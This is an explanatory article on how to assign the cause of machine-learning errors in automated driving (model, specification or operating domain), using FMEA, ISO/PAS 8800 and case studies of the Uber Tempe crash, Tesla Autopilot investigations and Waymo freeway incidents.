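The example uses about 52,000 images from German roads, and the developers remove those with signs that do not apply in the UK. This keeps the training data relevant, but the removed images would have been useful for testing how the detector handles foreign signs when a driver takes the car to mainland Europe.

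ISO/PAS 8800 requires the AI team to tell the developers of the wider system about any requirement that the AI system doesn't fully meet, or meets for only part of the input space. Suppose the team reports that its detector is unreliable on half-covered signs, and the car's developers do nothing about it. The detector still has a performance insufficiency, but the car's developers were wrong to rely on it.

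### One missed frame and one missed sign

The 95% requirement also shows how the same error can be assigned to the model or the specification, depending on how the requirement is read. Suppose two detectors each face 20 stop signs, with the same number of frames per sign. One misses 5% of the frames of every sign, while the other reads 19 signs perfectly and misses every frame of the twentieth. Both detect stop signs in 95% of frames overall, but a vehicle using the second may drive past a stop sign. Hawkins's wording allows two readings. If the requirement applies to all frames together, the second detector complies, and the requirement needs changing. If it applies to each sign separately, the detector has a performance insufficiency.

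Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023), in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, argue that safety depends on the pattern of errors over time. They start from a hazardous behaviour, such as a car failing to brake for an obstacle, and work back to the patterns of error that would cause it. One pattern is failing to detect the obstacle for more than a certain total time as the car approaches. A safety requirement can then limit how often that pattern occurs.

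We can do a simple version of this for a stop sign. A car at 30 mph travels 13.4 metres a second and needs about 30 metres to stop if it brakes at a comfortable 3 metres per second squared. If the sign becomes visible at 80 metres, the car has 50 metres, or about 3.7 seconds, in which to detect it. At ten frames a second, the detector could miss the first 37 frames and the car could still stop comfortably, ignoring the time it needs to react. The whole approach, including about 4.5 seconds of braking, lasts roughly 82 frames, so the detector would have missed about 45% of them. It would have failed its requirement by a wide margin even though the car behaved safely.

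Czarnecki and Kuwajima also point out that this comparison with the truth works only for perception. A car that predicts what other drivers will do has no single correct answer to match, since a driver at a junction could plausibly turn or continue. They would call it an error if the car ruled out a likely turn. Question 2 then becomes whether the specification required the car to allow for the turn, and question 3 whether competent drivers would have allowed for it.

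### Accurate outputs that cause harm

In *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components*, Smith, Denney and Pai (2020) separate three judgements that people tend to group together as "error". An output is accurate if it is close enough to the reference answer. It has failed if its error is larger than the requirement allows. It is unsafe if it crosses a safety threshold that engineers derive from the danger to the whole system.

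Hawkins's limit of 1.2 metres for a sign's position illustrates this. Suppose that engineers call a position accurate if it is within 0.5 metres, and that at one tight junction an error of more than 0.8 metres would assign the stop sign to the wrong road.

| Error in position | Accurate? | Meets the requirement? | Safe at this junction? | Where to look first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 m | Yes | Yes | Yes | No repair needed |
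| 0.6 m | No | Yes | Yes | No repair needed |
| 1.0 m | No | Yes | No | The requirement |
| 1.5 m | No | No | No | The model |

At 1.0 metre, the output is unsafe but has not failed as Smith and colleagues define the term. Avižienis and colleagues define failure more broadly, also counting service that meets a bad specification. The narrower definition helps an investigator distinguish a model that broke its requirement from a requirement that was too loose.

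An output can even be accurate and still hazardous. In an example from Smith and colleagues, a lane-keeping system correctly measures the distance to lane markings that road workers have removed but that have left visible traces of paint. The car follows the old lane into a neighbouring one. Smith and colleagues attribute this to training data that did not account for removed markings. The reference answer is also partly at fault. If annotators had to label every visible line, the model learned the task as specified, but the specification should have required them to label the lane that drivers must use now.

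They also distinguish expected performance, which engineers anticipated based on the requirements and earlier tests, from unexpected performance. Combining this distinction with accuracy gives four hazard contribution modes: expected and accurate, expected with error, unexpected and accurate, and unexpected with error. An output falls under one of these modes only if it can lead to a hazardous state.

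Smith and colleagues illustrate an unexpected but accurate output with an uncrewed aircraft trained by reinforcement learning to avoid collisions. When another aircraft suddenly approaches head-on, it banks left, as its training rewarded. The rules of the air require both aircraft to turn right, so the other pilot does, and the two may collide. Better data and requirements can prevent many of the expected hazards. For unexpected ones, they put more weight on detecting trouble during operation and on safeguards elsewhere in the system.

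### The three images as rows in an FMEA

Smith and colleagues intend their modes to supplement FMEA, and the five questions can do the same. The questions help fill in the cause of each failure and choose an owner, the person or team responsible for the control.

For the three images, suppose the car's specification includes driving in snow and requires the car to hand control to the driver before it leaves the country. The detector's only permitted outputs are the names of the domestic signs and "no sign". When the car meets the foreign sign, it is using an outdated map with the border in the wrong place.

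| Image | Failure mode | Effect | Cause | Control | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear stop sign | Reports "no sign" for a legible stop sign | Car may enter the junction without slowing | Too few training images from this angle | Test each sign from many angles; limit runs of missed frames | Model team |
| Half-covered sign | Reports "no sign" for a sign that nobody can identify | Car treats the junction as having no sign | Specification has no output for an unreadable sign | Add "cannot tell"; slow down when the detector reports it | Engineers who write the detector's specification |
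| Foreign sign | Detector keeps reporting "no sign" after the car leaves its domain | Car ignores the sign while the driver assumes that it is reading signs | Border check uses an outdated map | Update the map daily; hand over well before the border | Team responsible for the domain check |

The questions classify the error on the clear sign as a performance insufficiency, the error on the half-covered sign as an insufficiency of specification and the error on the foreign sign as a missed domain exit. The causes in the table are assumed, and a real investigator would have to confirm them, for example by retraining the model with added images from the missing angle and checking whether it then reads the clear sign. The daily update comes from Abbaspour and colleagues, who require the car to synchronise its maps at least once every 24 hours.

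*Introducing The ML FMEA*, by Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues, mostly at the self-driving lorry developer Torc Robotics, analyses the process of building a model instead of the model's parts. It divides the process into eleven steps, from requesting data to analysing feedback after release, and lists possible failures and remedies for each.

Their method would put the clear stop sign under "Collect Data", where a failure to collect enough images calls for more varied sampling. Similarly, Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, call data "out of distribution" but inside the operational domain a defect specific to machine learning. They propose searching for test images that expose such defects. The model's score should fall at first when testers add these images, because the test is harder and the model has not changed.

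The half-covered sign fits the process less well, because Schmitt and colleagues have no separate step for labelling. They mention cleaning up noisy labels as an example under "Preprocess Data", but this cleaning could make the error worse. If the team treats a 3–2 split between annotators as noise and replaces it with five votes for "stop", the training data no longer shows that the sign was unreadable.

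For the foreign sign, the nearest entry is a recommendation to restrict data collection by place where necessary. That helps the team train a model for one country, but it doesn't help the car detect that it has left that country. Schmitt and colleagues sort the failures they found into data issues, model limitations and deployment limitations. They have no separate category for a wrong requirement, although their first step calls for a clear definition of the problem. Their FMEA is therefore most useful after an investigator has traced an error to the data or the training, when it can help find the step that went wrong. They acknowledge that they have yet to demonstrate the method's benefits on a real example.

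Like many FMEAs, this FMEA ranks risks by multiplying ratings for severity, occurrence and difficulty of detection. On the usual scale of 1 to 10, ratings of 9, 2 and 2 give 36, as do 3, 4 and 3. A team that looks only at the product would give a rare fatal error the same priority as a more common nuisance. Testing the model can't supply the occurrence rating for the foreign sign, because that rating depends on how often drivers cross the border.

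### Changing the domain after a failure

A maker who dislikes the answer to question 1 can try to change it. For example, after a car misreads a snowy sign, the maker might revise the domain to exclude snow and reclassify the error as use outside the domain.

Burton's failure rate is the share of inputs that get an unacceptable output, counting only inputs that meet the developers' assumptions. Like Pai's failure probability, it excludes inputs outside the domain, so narrowing the domain can lower it.

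Suppose cars meet 10,000 stop signs and miss 200 of them, a failure rate of 2%. They miss 90 of the 9,000 signs they meet in clear weather and 110 of the 1,000 they meet in snow. If the maker excludes snow from the model's domain, the failure rate falls to 90/9,000, or 1%, even though the model hasn't changed and the cars still miss the same 200 signs.

Narrowing the domain can still be the right response to the 110 missed signs. Burton expects that for many applications, developers will have to restrict what they ask of the system, including the situations it has to handle, to make a convincing case for safety. A carmaker that discovers its detector is poor in snow ought to stop cars from relying on it in snow until engineers have fixed it. Treating every change to the domain as cheating would discourage such precautions.

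The maker should therefore date each version of the domain, and investigators should judge an error by the version in force when it happened. The maker also has to count exits from the domain. Once the domain excludes snow, each of the 1,000 snowy signs counts as an exit, because the car should not be driving itself there. If the car detects 800 of these exits and hands over to the driver in time, 200 missed exits remain. At the old rate, the detector would miss 22 of the signs at those 200 exits, so the total number of missed signs would fall from 200 to 112, but drivers would have to do without the system at the other 800 snowy signs. If the car never detects the snow, all 200 missed signs remain and the maker also has 1,000 missed exits to explain.

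A maker could avoid revising anything by writing a very narrow domain before release, knowing that drivers will ignore it. Question 5 covers this case because it concerns whether the use was foreseeable, and European law now applies a similar test. The European Union's new product liability directive covers products, including software, that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Under the directive, a product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect, taking into account its reasonably foreseeable use. That use includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, such as a lapse of concentration. A warning alone does not make a defective product safe. A line in the manual that excludes snow may therefore give a maker little protection if the car lets drivers switch the system on in a blizzard.

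### When the specification takes the blame

The specification of a learned model always has gaps, so the developers of a weak model could also blame almost any error on a gap. If the detector misses a stop sign that leans ten degrees to the left, they can reply that no requirement mentioned leaning signs.

This reply fails at question 2. "Detect stop signs" already covers a leaning stop sign, just as a requirement to stop at red lights covers lights on unusually tall poles. A specification can settle an answer without listing every variation. Burton recommends making broad requirements more precise, for example by stating the distance at which the model must detect a pedestrian, how much of the person may be hidden and how many misclassifications in a row are tolerable. These details set limits for borderline cases, but a case shouldn't be exempt just because the specification doesn't mention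 it.

Blaming the specification also doesn't excuse the maker, who is responsible for the specification. When the same company writes the specification and trains the model, the label mainly determines which team has work to do. When a carmaker buys the detector from a supplier, the label may determine who pays. The supplier would prefer to call the error an insufficiency of specification, while the carmaker would prefer to call it a performance insufficiency. They should agree on how to answer questions 2 and 3 before the car goes on sale, including who will choose the competent people.

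But investigators can also make the opposite mistake of blaming a model for not meeting a requirement that nobody specified. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises ISO/PAS 8800 for assuming that engineers have already turned the acceptable risk for the whole car into error rates for its AI components. It argues that they have not done this for Level 3 cars, which drive themselves in some conditions but need a driver ready to take over. A model team could then meet its target and still supply a detector that makes the car dangerous. Retraining the model would not correct the target.

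Giving the same specification and data to a second team can help identify the cause of an error. If the second team's model reads the leaning sign correctly, the first model's training or design is probably to blame. If both models miss the sign, the cause may be the shared data or specification, though two models can also have the same weakness. Neither result is conclusive, but the comparison is better evidence than each side's account of what the requirement meant. Once the team finds a real gap in the data or specification, it should close that gap so that the next error of the same kind counts as a model failure.

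### Errors with several causes

Every path through the five questions ends in one main result, but an accident may need several things to go wrong. ISO calls an insufficiency "multiple-point" if it leads to hazardous behaviour, or to a failure to deal with foreseeable misuse, only in combination with insufficiencies in other elements. In one ISO example, a car steers itself on a motorway under the driver's supervision, and a camera checks that the driver is paying attention. Harm occurs only if the steering system chooses a wrong path, the driver is inattentive, and the camera fails to detect the inattention.

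Suppose the steering error happens once in 1,000 hours, the driver is inattentive 1/20 of the time, and the camera misses 1/50 of inattentive drivers. If these are independent, all three coincide once in

1,000 × 20 × 50 = 1,000,000 hours.

Halving any one of the three rates halves the risk, and eliminating any one prevents the accident, so asking what percentage of the accident each one caused makes little sense. A report that recorded only "driver misuse" would be accurate, but engineers who read it might leave both insufficiencies in place.

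*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) similarly notes that, in its own version of FMEA, a single cause can contribute to failures at several levels of a system. Czarnecki and Kuwajima describe errors passing between components, such as when a perception error leads to a wrong prediction and then to a bad plan. Several teams could then each truthfully report that their component made an error.

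Companies still have reasons to want a single label for each failure. A regulator who counts failures needs each accident to appear once, and a repair may never get done if everybody is responsible for it. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* lists unclear escalation paths and incomplete incident classification among the organisational conditions that affect how companies handle technical failures. A long list of contributing causes could make both conditions worse.

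The investigator can give the accident one case number and make one person responsible for closing it, while still asking the five questions separately for each component. In the motorway example, this would produce one FMEA row for the steering system and another for the driver-monitoring camera, each with its own cause and owner. The record should also include the driver's inattention, since the camera was there to detect it.

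The rows should also list the triggering conditions, because the calculation above assumed that the two insufficiencies occur independently. Low sun might dazzle both the road-facing camera and the driver-monitoring camera. If every steering error happened in low sun and the driver-monitoring camera never worked in it, the accident would occur once in 20,000 hours instead of once in a million. Two teams working on separate rows could easily miss this unless both had listed low sun as a triggering condition.

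## Driving incidents in which the cause was disputed

We made up the motorway example, so we knew which parts had gone wrong. After a real incident, investigators have to work from recordings and interviews, and they may name a different cause from the regulator or the manufacturer. Incidents involving Uber, Tesla and Waymo show how far the published facts can establish the cause.

### A pedestrian with a bicycle in Tempe

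On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US agency that investigates accidents without assigning blame, reported on the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The road was dry and had working streetlights, but there was no crossing there. An automated system was driving at about 45 mph, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency.

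The car was within Uber's written limits, which allowed testing on mapped urban and rural roads at up to 45 mph, day or night, except in heavy rain or snow. The limits did not exclude roads where people might cross outside a crosswalk, but the software made little allowance for them. To predict an object's path, the software assigned it a likely goal, such as continuing along its lane, but it assigned no goal to pedestrians outside a crosswalk. It could still infer from their movement that they were crossing, but only while it kept classifying them as pedestrians.

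It never classified this woman as one:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane next to the car's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
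| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Whenever the classification changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path. Each time, it treated a woman who had been walking steadily across the road as a new object.

The system detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to delay braking for one second, to keep false alarms from making the car brake hard unnecessarily. After that second, the system would brake hard only if this could prevent the crash altogether. It no longer could, so the system sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently. The operator had been looking down towards a phone that was streaming a television show, and looked up about a second before impact. The car hit the woman at 39 mph. The Volvo's own emergency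 braking might have helped, but Uber had switched it off during automated driving to avoid radar interference.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of its operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing causes. It also cited two further factors: the woman crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's oversight of testing was insufficient.

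The NTSB also found that Uber had not adequately managed the risk from its system's known kinds of limitation, including its inability to classify this pedestrian and predict her path. A reader who saw only the probable cause might miss this and conclude that the software was not to blame. Uber put an operator in the car because it expected the software to make mistakes, so the operator's inattention doesn't make the software's behavior correct.

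Applying the five questions from the previous section to the software gives at least two results. The misclassification is a performance insufficiency, provided that Uber's specification counted someone pushing a bicycle as a pedestrian. The missing goal is an insufficiency of specification. Uber could hardly call such crossings unforeseeable. Its operators routinely met people crossing away from crosswalks, Uber trained them to expect this, and its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times.

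A rough calculation suggests that the path prediction mattered more than the label. Uber capped automatic braking at 7 metres per second squared and its rate of increase at 5 metres per second cubed. Within those limits, a car at 44.6 mph needs about 42 metres to stop, and the car was about 50 metres away when the system first classified the woman as a bicycle. Ignoring any processing delay, the car could have stopped in time if the software had predicted that this "bicycle" was crossing the road, even without recognising a pedestrian.

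It is unclear why the classification kept changing. The training data might have contained too few people pushing bicycles, or annotators might have labelled them inconsistently, but the NTSB's findings do not establish either explanation.

Uber changed its software and test procedures before it resumed testing in December 2018. The software now kept an object's history when its classification changed, and could assume that a pedestrian meant to cross at any point on the road. It no longer held back emergency braking, and it would brake hard even if this could only make a crash less severe. The Volvo's own emergency braking stayed on. Uber also put a second operator in the car, monitored operators' attention in real time and limited testing to a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph.

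Uber then simulated the crash with software from September 2018. The new version classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original impact, predicted her path and braked in time. This is good evidence that the new software would have prevented the crash, but weaker evidence about what caused it. The simulation combined a correct classification with a better path prediction, so it doesn't show whether either alone would have been enough.

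### Autopilot on roads it was not meant for

Tesla's Autopilot steers and controls speed, but the driver has to supervise it throughout. On 7 May 2016, a driver using Autopilot near Williston, Florida, died when the car hit the side of a lorry that was turning across the highway. The NTSB published its findings in *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017).

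The car's software did not follow the domain described in Tesla's owner's manual. The manual said that Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot, was intended for highways and limited-access roads, which drivers enter and leave by ramps. Traffic could cross the Williston road at junctions, but the software treated it as a "preferred roadway" and would have allowed speeds up to 90 mph. The driver had set 74 mph, 9 mph over the limit.

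The car's records contain no sign that it detected the lorry. It did not slow down or warn the driver, and its emergency braking did not activate. During the 37 minutes that Autopilot was on, the system detected the driver's hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds. The two drivers could have had up to about ten seconds to see each other.

The NTSB and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the US, largely agreed on what the car had done but differed on what to compare it with. NHTSA announced in January 2017 that it had found no defect in Autopilot or the emergency braking, and no incident in which they had failed to perform as designed. Emergency braking systems at the time were meant to prevent rear-end collisions, and none of the manufacturers NHTSA surveyed had designed theirs to brake for crossing traffic.

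The NTSB accepted that Autopilot was not designed to identify the crossing lorry, but asked why a driver could use it where lorries cross. It said the probable cause was the lorry driver's failure to give way and the car driver's inattention due to overreliance on automation. It added that Autopilot's design contributed by letting the driver disengage from driving for long periods and use the system in ways Tesla warned against.

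Both conclusions can be true, because a system that performs as designed can still fail in Avižienis and colleagues' sense. Under the five questions, the car was outside its written domain, nothing required it to detect this, and Tesla could have foreseen the use. That makes the problem an insufficiency of specification in how the boundary was enforced. Blocking Autopilot on that road would probably have made the driver pay more attention, but it might not have saved him.

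Tesla shortened the time that drivers could keep their hands off the wheel before a warning, and made Autosteer unavailable for up to an hour after a driver ignored three rounds of alerts. Drivers could still use Autopilot on any road with adequate lane markings. The NTSB recommended that manufacturers restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for.

*Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes a later and much larger NHTSA investigation, which reviewed 956 crashes in which someone had initially alleged that Autopilot was in use. NHTSA set aside many of them, for example because another vehicle was at fault or Autopilot was not fully engaged. In 211 crashes, the front of the Tesla had hit a vehicle, person or object in its path, and 13 of these were fatal. NHTSA could measure how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver in 109 of the 211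 crashes, and in 59 of those it was at least five seconds.

One of the fatal crashes closely resembled the one in Williston. In July 2023, a Tesla travelling at highway speed in Warrenton, Virginia, hit the side of a lorry turning across a rural highway. NHTSA concluded that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid the crash.

This time NHTSA did find a defect. It criticised Tesla for "mismatching a weak driver engagement system with Autopilot's permissive operating capabilities", and argued that the name "Autopilot" encouraged drivers to trust the system too much. The evidence that drivers failed to supervise Autopilot is stronger than the evidence that they used it outside its stated domain. The 59 crashes suggest that drivers were not watching, but NHTSA did not report how many happened on roads outside that domain. An inattentive driver can also hit a stationary vehicle on a motorway,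 where Autopilot is meant to work.

In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars. In its filing, which AutoInformed quotes, Tesla described Autosteer as intended for controlled-access highways unless it was operating with a separate city-streets feature. Tesla conceded that its controls might not be enough to prevent misuse, but according to Digital Dealer it did not agree with NHTSA's analysis. Tesla's *Update Vehicle Firmware to Prevent Driver Misuse of Autosteer* describes a remedy that included more prominent alerts and suspension for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. Drivers could still use Autosteer outside controlled-access highways, but with extra checks.

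Four months later, NHTSA opened another investigation, *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024), because it doubted the remedy was adequate. It had identified 20 crashes involving cars that had received the update. Tesla had also told the agency that drivers had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse that part. In NHTSA's own tests, reported in PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024), updated cars with the camera obscured began their warnings no differently from cars without the update.

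The 20 crashes alone do not prove that the update was useless, since we would need to know how many there would have been without it. Tesla had updated 98.6% of the recalled cars by July 2025, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2025), but this figure measures only how many cars had the software, not whether it worked.

In April 2019, a Tesla driver in Florida who was using Autopilot bent down to pick up a phone. The car ran a red light and a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring her boyfriend. 凤凰网科技 (2026), a Chinese technology news site, reports that a jury found Tesla 33% responsible in August 2025 and ordered it to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. In July 2026, the attorneys general of three states asked an appeals court to overturn the verdict or reduce the punitive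 damages.

This crash happened on a road with a stop sign, so it also raises the question of whether Tesla should have restricted the system to controlled-access highways. A court needs a percentage to decide who pays, but the jury's 33% doesn't answer this question because it could reflect the warnings, the lack of a road restriction, the marketing or a combination of them.

### Waymo, school buses and closed lanes

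Waymo's taxis have no driver, so their incidents can't be attributed to a driver's inattention. In September 2025, one of them in Atlanta drove around the front of a school bus that had stopped with its lights flashing and its stop arm out. NHTSA opened an investigation the next month. Waymo said the lights and stop sign had not been visible from the car's angle. After Austin's school district reported further violations, Waymo recalled the software on about 3,000 cars in December.

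The correct behaviour was clear, because the law requires drivers to stop for a bus in that state. If Waymo was right about the angle, its car lacked the information it needed, as did the detector looking at the snowy sign. But a stopped school bus is a reason to wait until the car can see whether the bus's lights are flashing. A poor view might therefore explain the mistake without excusing it, and it would not explain an error by a car that could see the lights clearly.

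In November 2026, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, California. Another appeared to try to get past highway patrol officers who were running a traffic break, in which police slow or hold back all the traffic behind them. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways from 11 November. *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026) reports that the restriction covers both Waymo's deployment and driverless-testing permits.

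In a statement to KQED for *'Hazard to Public Safety'*, a DMV spokesperson blamed "recurring incursions" into construction zones where people were working. The DMV had already imposed restrictions after similar incidents on 18 May, and Waymo had taken corrective action. Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026) reports that Waymo also recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June over a software issue that could make them enter a closed freeway construction zone and keep driving.

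Waymo disputed the harm more than the events. According to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026), a company spokesperson said the incidents near the Route 101 construction site had caused no injuries or collisions. Waymo paused its freeway service in other states too, to "evaluate our performance". The cars could still have failed, because under the ISO terms behaviour can be hazardous even if no one happens to be in the way.

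It is unclear whether the three cars were inside their domain. Aguilar Prieto (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* that Waymo had allowed freeway driving in five areas, including the San Francisco Bay Area. One could argue that the cars left their domain when they passed the cones, because a construction closure is a different kind of place from the open freeway around it, just as the sample domain includes motorways but excludes roadworks.

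The car was still inside its domain as it approached the closure, though, and it needed to detect the closure then and stay out. A closed lane is like a red light. The car may not drive through it, but nobody would argue that a car that runs a red light has left its domain and that its maker therefore isn't responsible. Entering the closed lane is an error inside the domain if the domain includes roadworks and a missed domain exit if it doesn't, and in either case the car has failed.

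The published facts therefore support attributing the incursions to Waymo's driving system, but they don't identify which part of it was at fault. The cars might have failed to detect the cones, or detected them and misjudged which lane was closed. An outdated map or a bad plan could have had the same result. Poorly placed cones could also have contributed, although a maker should expect its cars to encounter some.

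The cause is even less clear in the traffic break incident. The car may have failed to recognise the patrol vehicles' manoeuvre, or it may have recognised it but had no rule for responding, and these are different faults. If the specification omitted traffic breaks, that would be an insufficiency of specification, because most competent drivers would agree that the car should stay behind the police.

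The repeated incursions could mean that the earlier repair addressed the wrong cause, that it worked at some closures but not others, or that the November cars had a separate fault. Outsiders could decide between these explanations only if Waymo released what each car detected and planned as it approached the closure. The DMV has required Waymo to demonstrate effective corrective action before it can return to the freeways.

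### Where the repairs were made

| Incidents | Model or specification | Boundary | Supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe | Keeps an object's history; allows for people crossing anywhere; brakes to soften a crash | One-mile test loop at up to 25 mph | Second operator; live monitoring of attention |
| Autopilot | No change to the detection of crossing lorries among the published remedies | Extra checks outside controlled-access highways | Earlier and more prominent warnings; suspension for inattentive drivers |
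| Waymo | Recalls over software affecting school buses and freeway closures | No driverless cars on California freeways | No onboard driver |

The repair column does not establish what caused an incident because, as in the motorway example, removing any one of several contributing causes can prevent an accident. Tesla's change to its warnings does not prove that the warnings were the problem, nor does the DMV's removal of the freeways prove that the domain was too wide. An attentive operator would probably have avoided the Tempe crash or made it less severe, and the Volvo's emergency braking might have done the same, but neither would have corrected the software's prediction.

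The choice of repair also depends on who is making it. The DMV can change a permit within days but cannot rewrite Waymo's software. Its ban will keep driverless Waymos out of every closed freeway lane in California whether the fault lies in detecting cones or in planning, so the ban's success would not be evidence for either explanation. Similar problems may remain on city streets. In a July 2026 letter to the whole industry, quoted by Claims Journal, the head of NHTSA complained about driverless vehicles that failed to respond to cones, flares and flashing lights.

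A manufacturer may prefer a repair that is cheap or implies less liability. Adding warnings for drivers is easier than making the car detect crossing lorries reliably, and it is consistent with the claim that the driver misused the car. A careful manufacturer will also repair things that did not cause the accident, so a repair does not amount to admitting what the cause was. Uber, for example, made improvements to its system that might have made no difference to the crash in Tempe.

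Replaying the recorded incident with one change at a time would give better evidence. Uber could have run the original software with only the object's history restored, then with only the new crossing goal, and then with only the correct classification. If restoring the history alone had stopped the car, the software could have avoided the crash without better recognition of pedestrians. If only a combination of changes had worked, each fault they corrected would need its own row in the FMEA.
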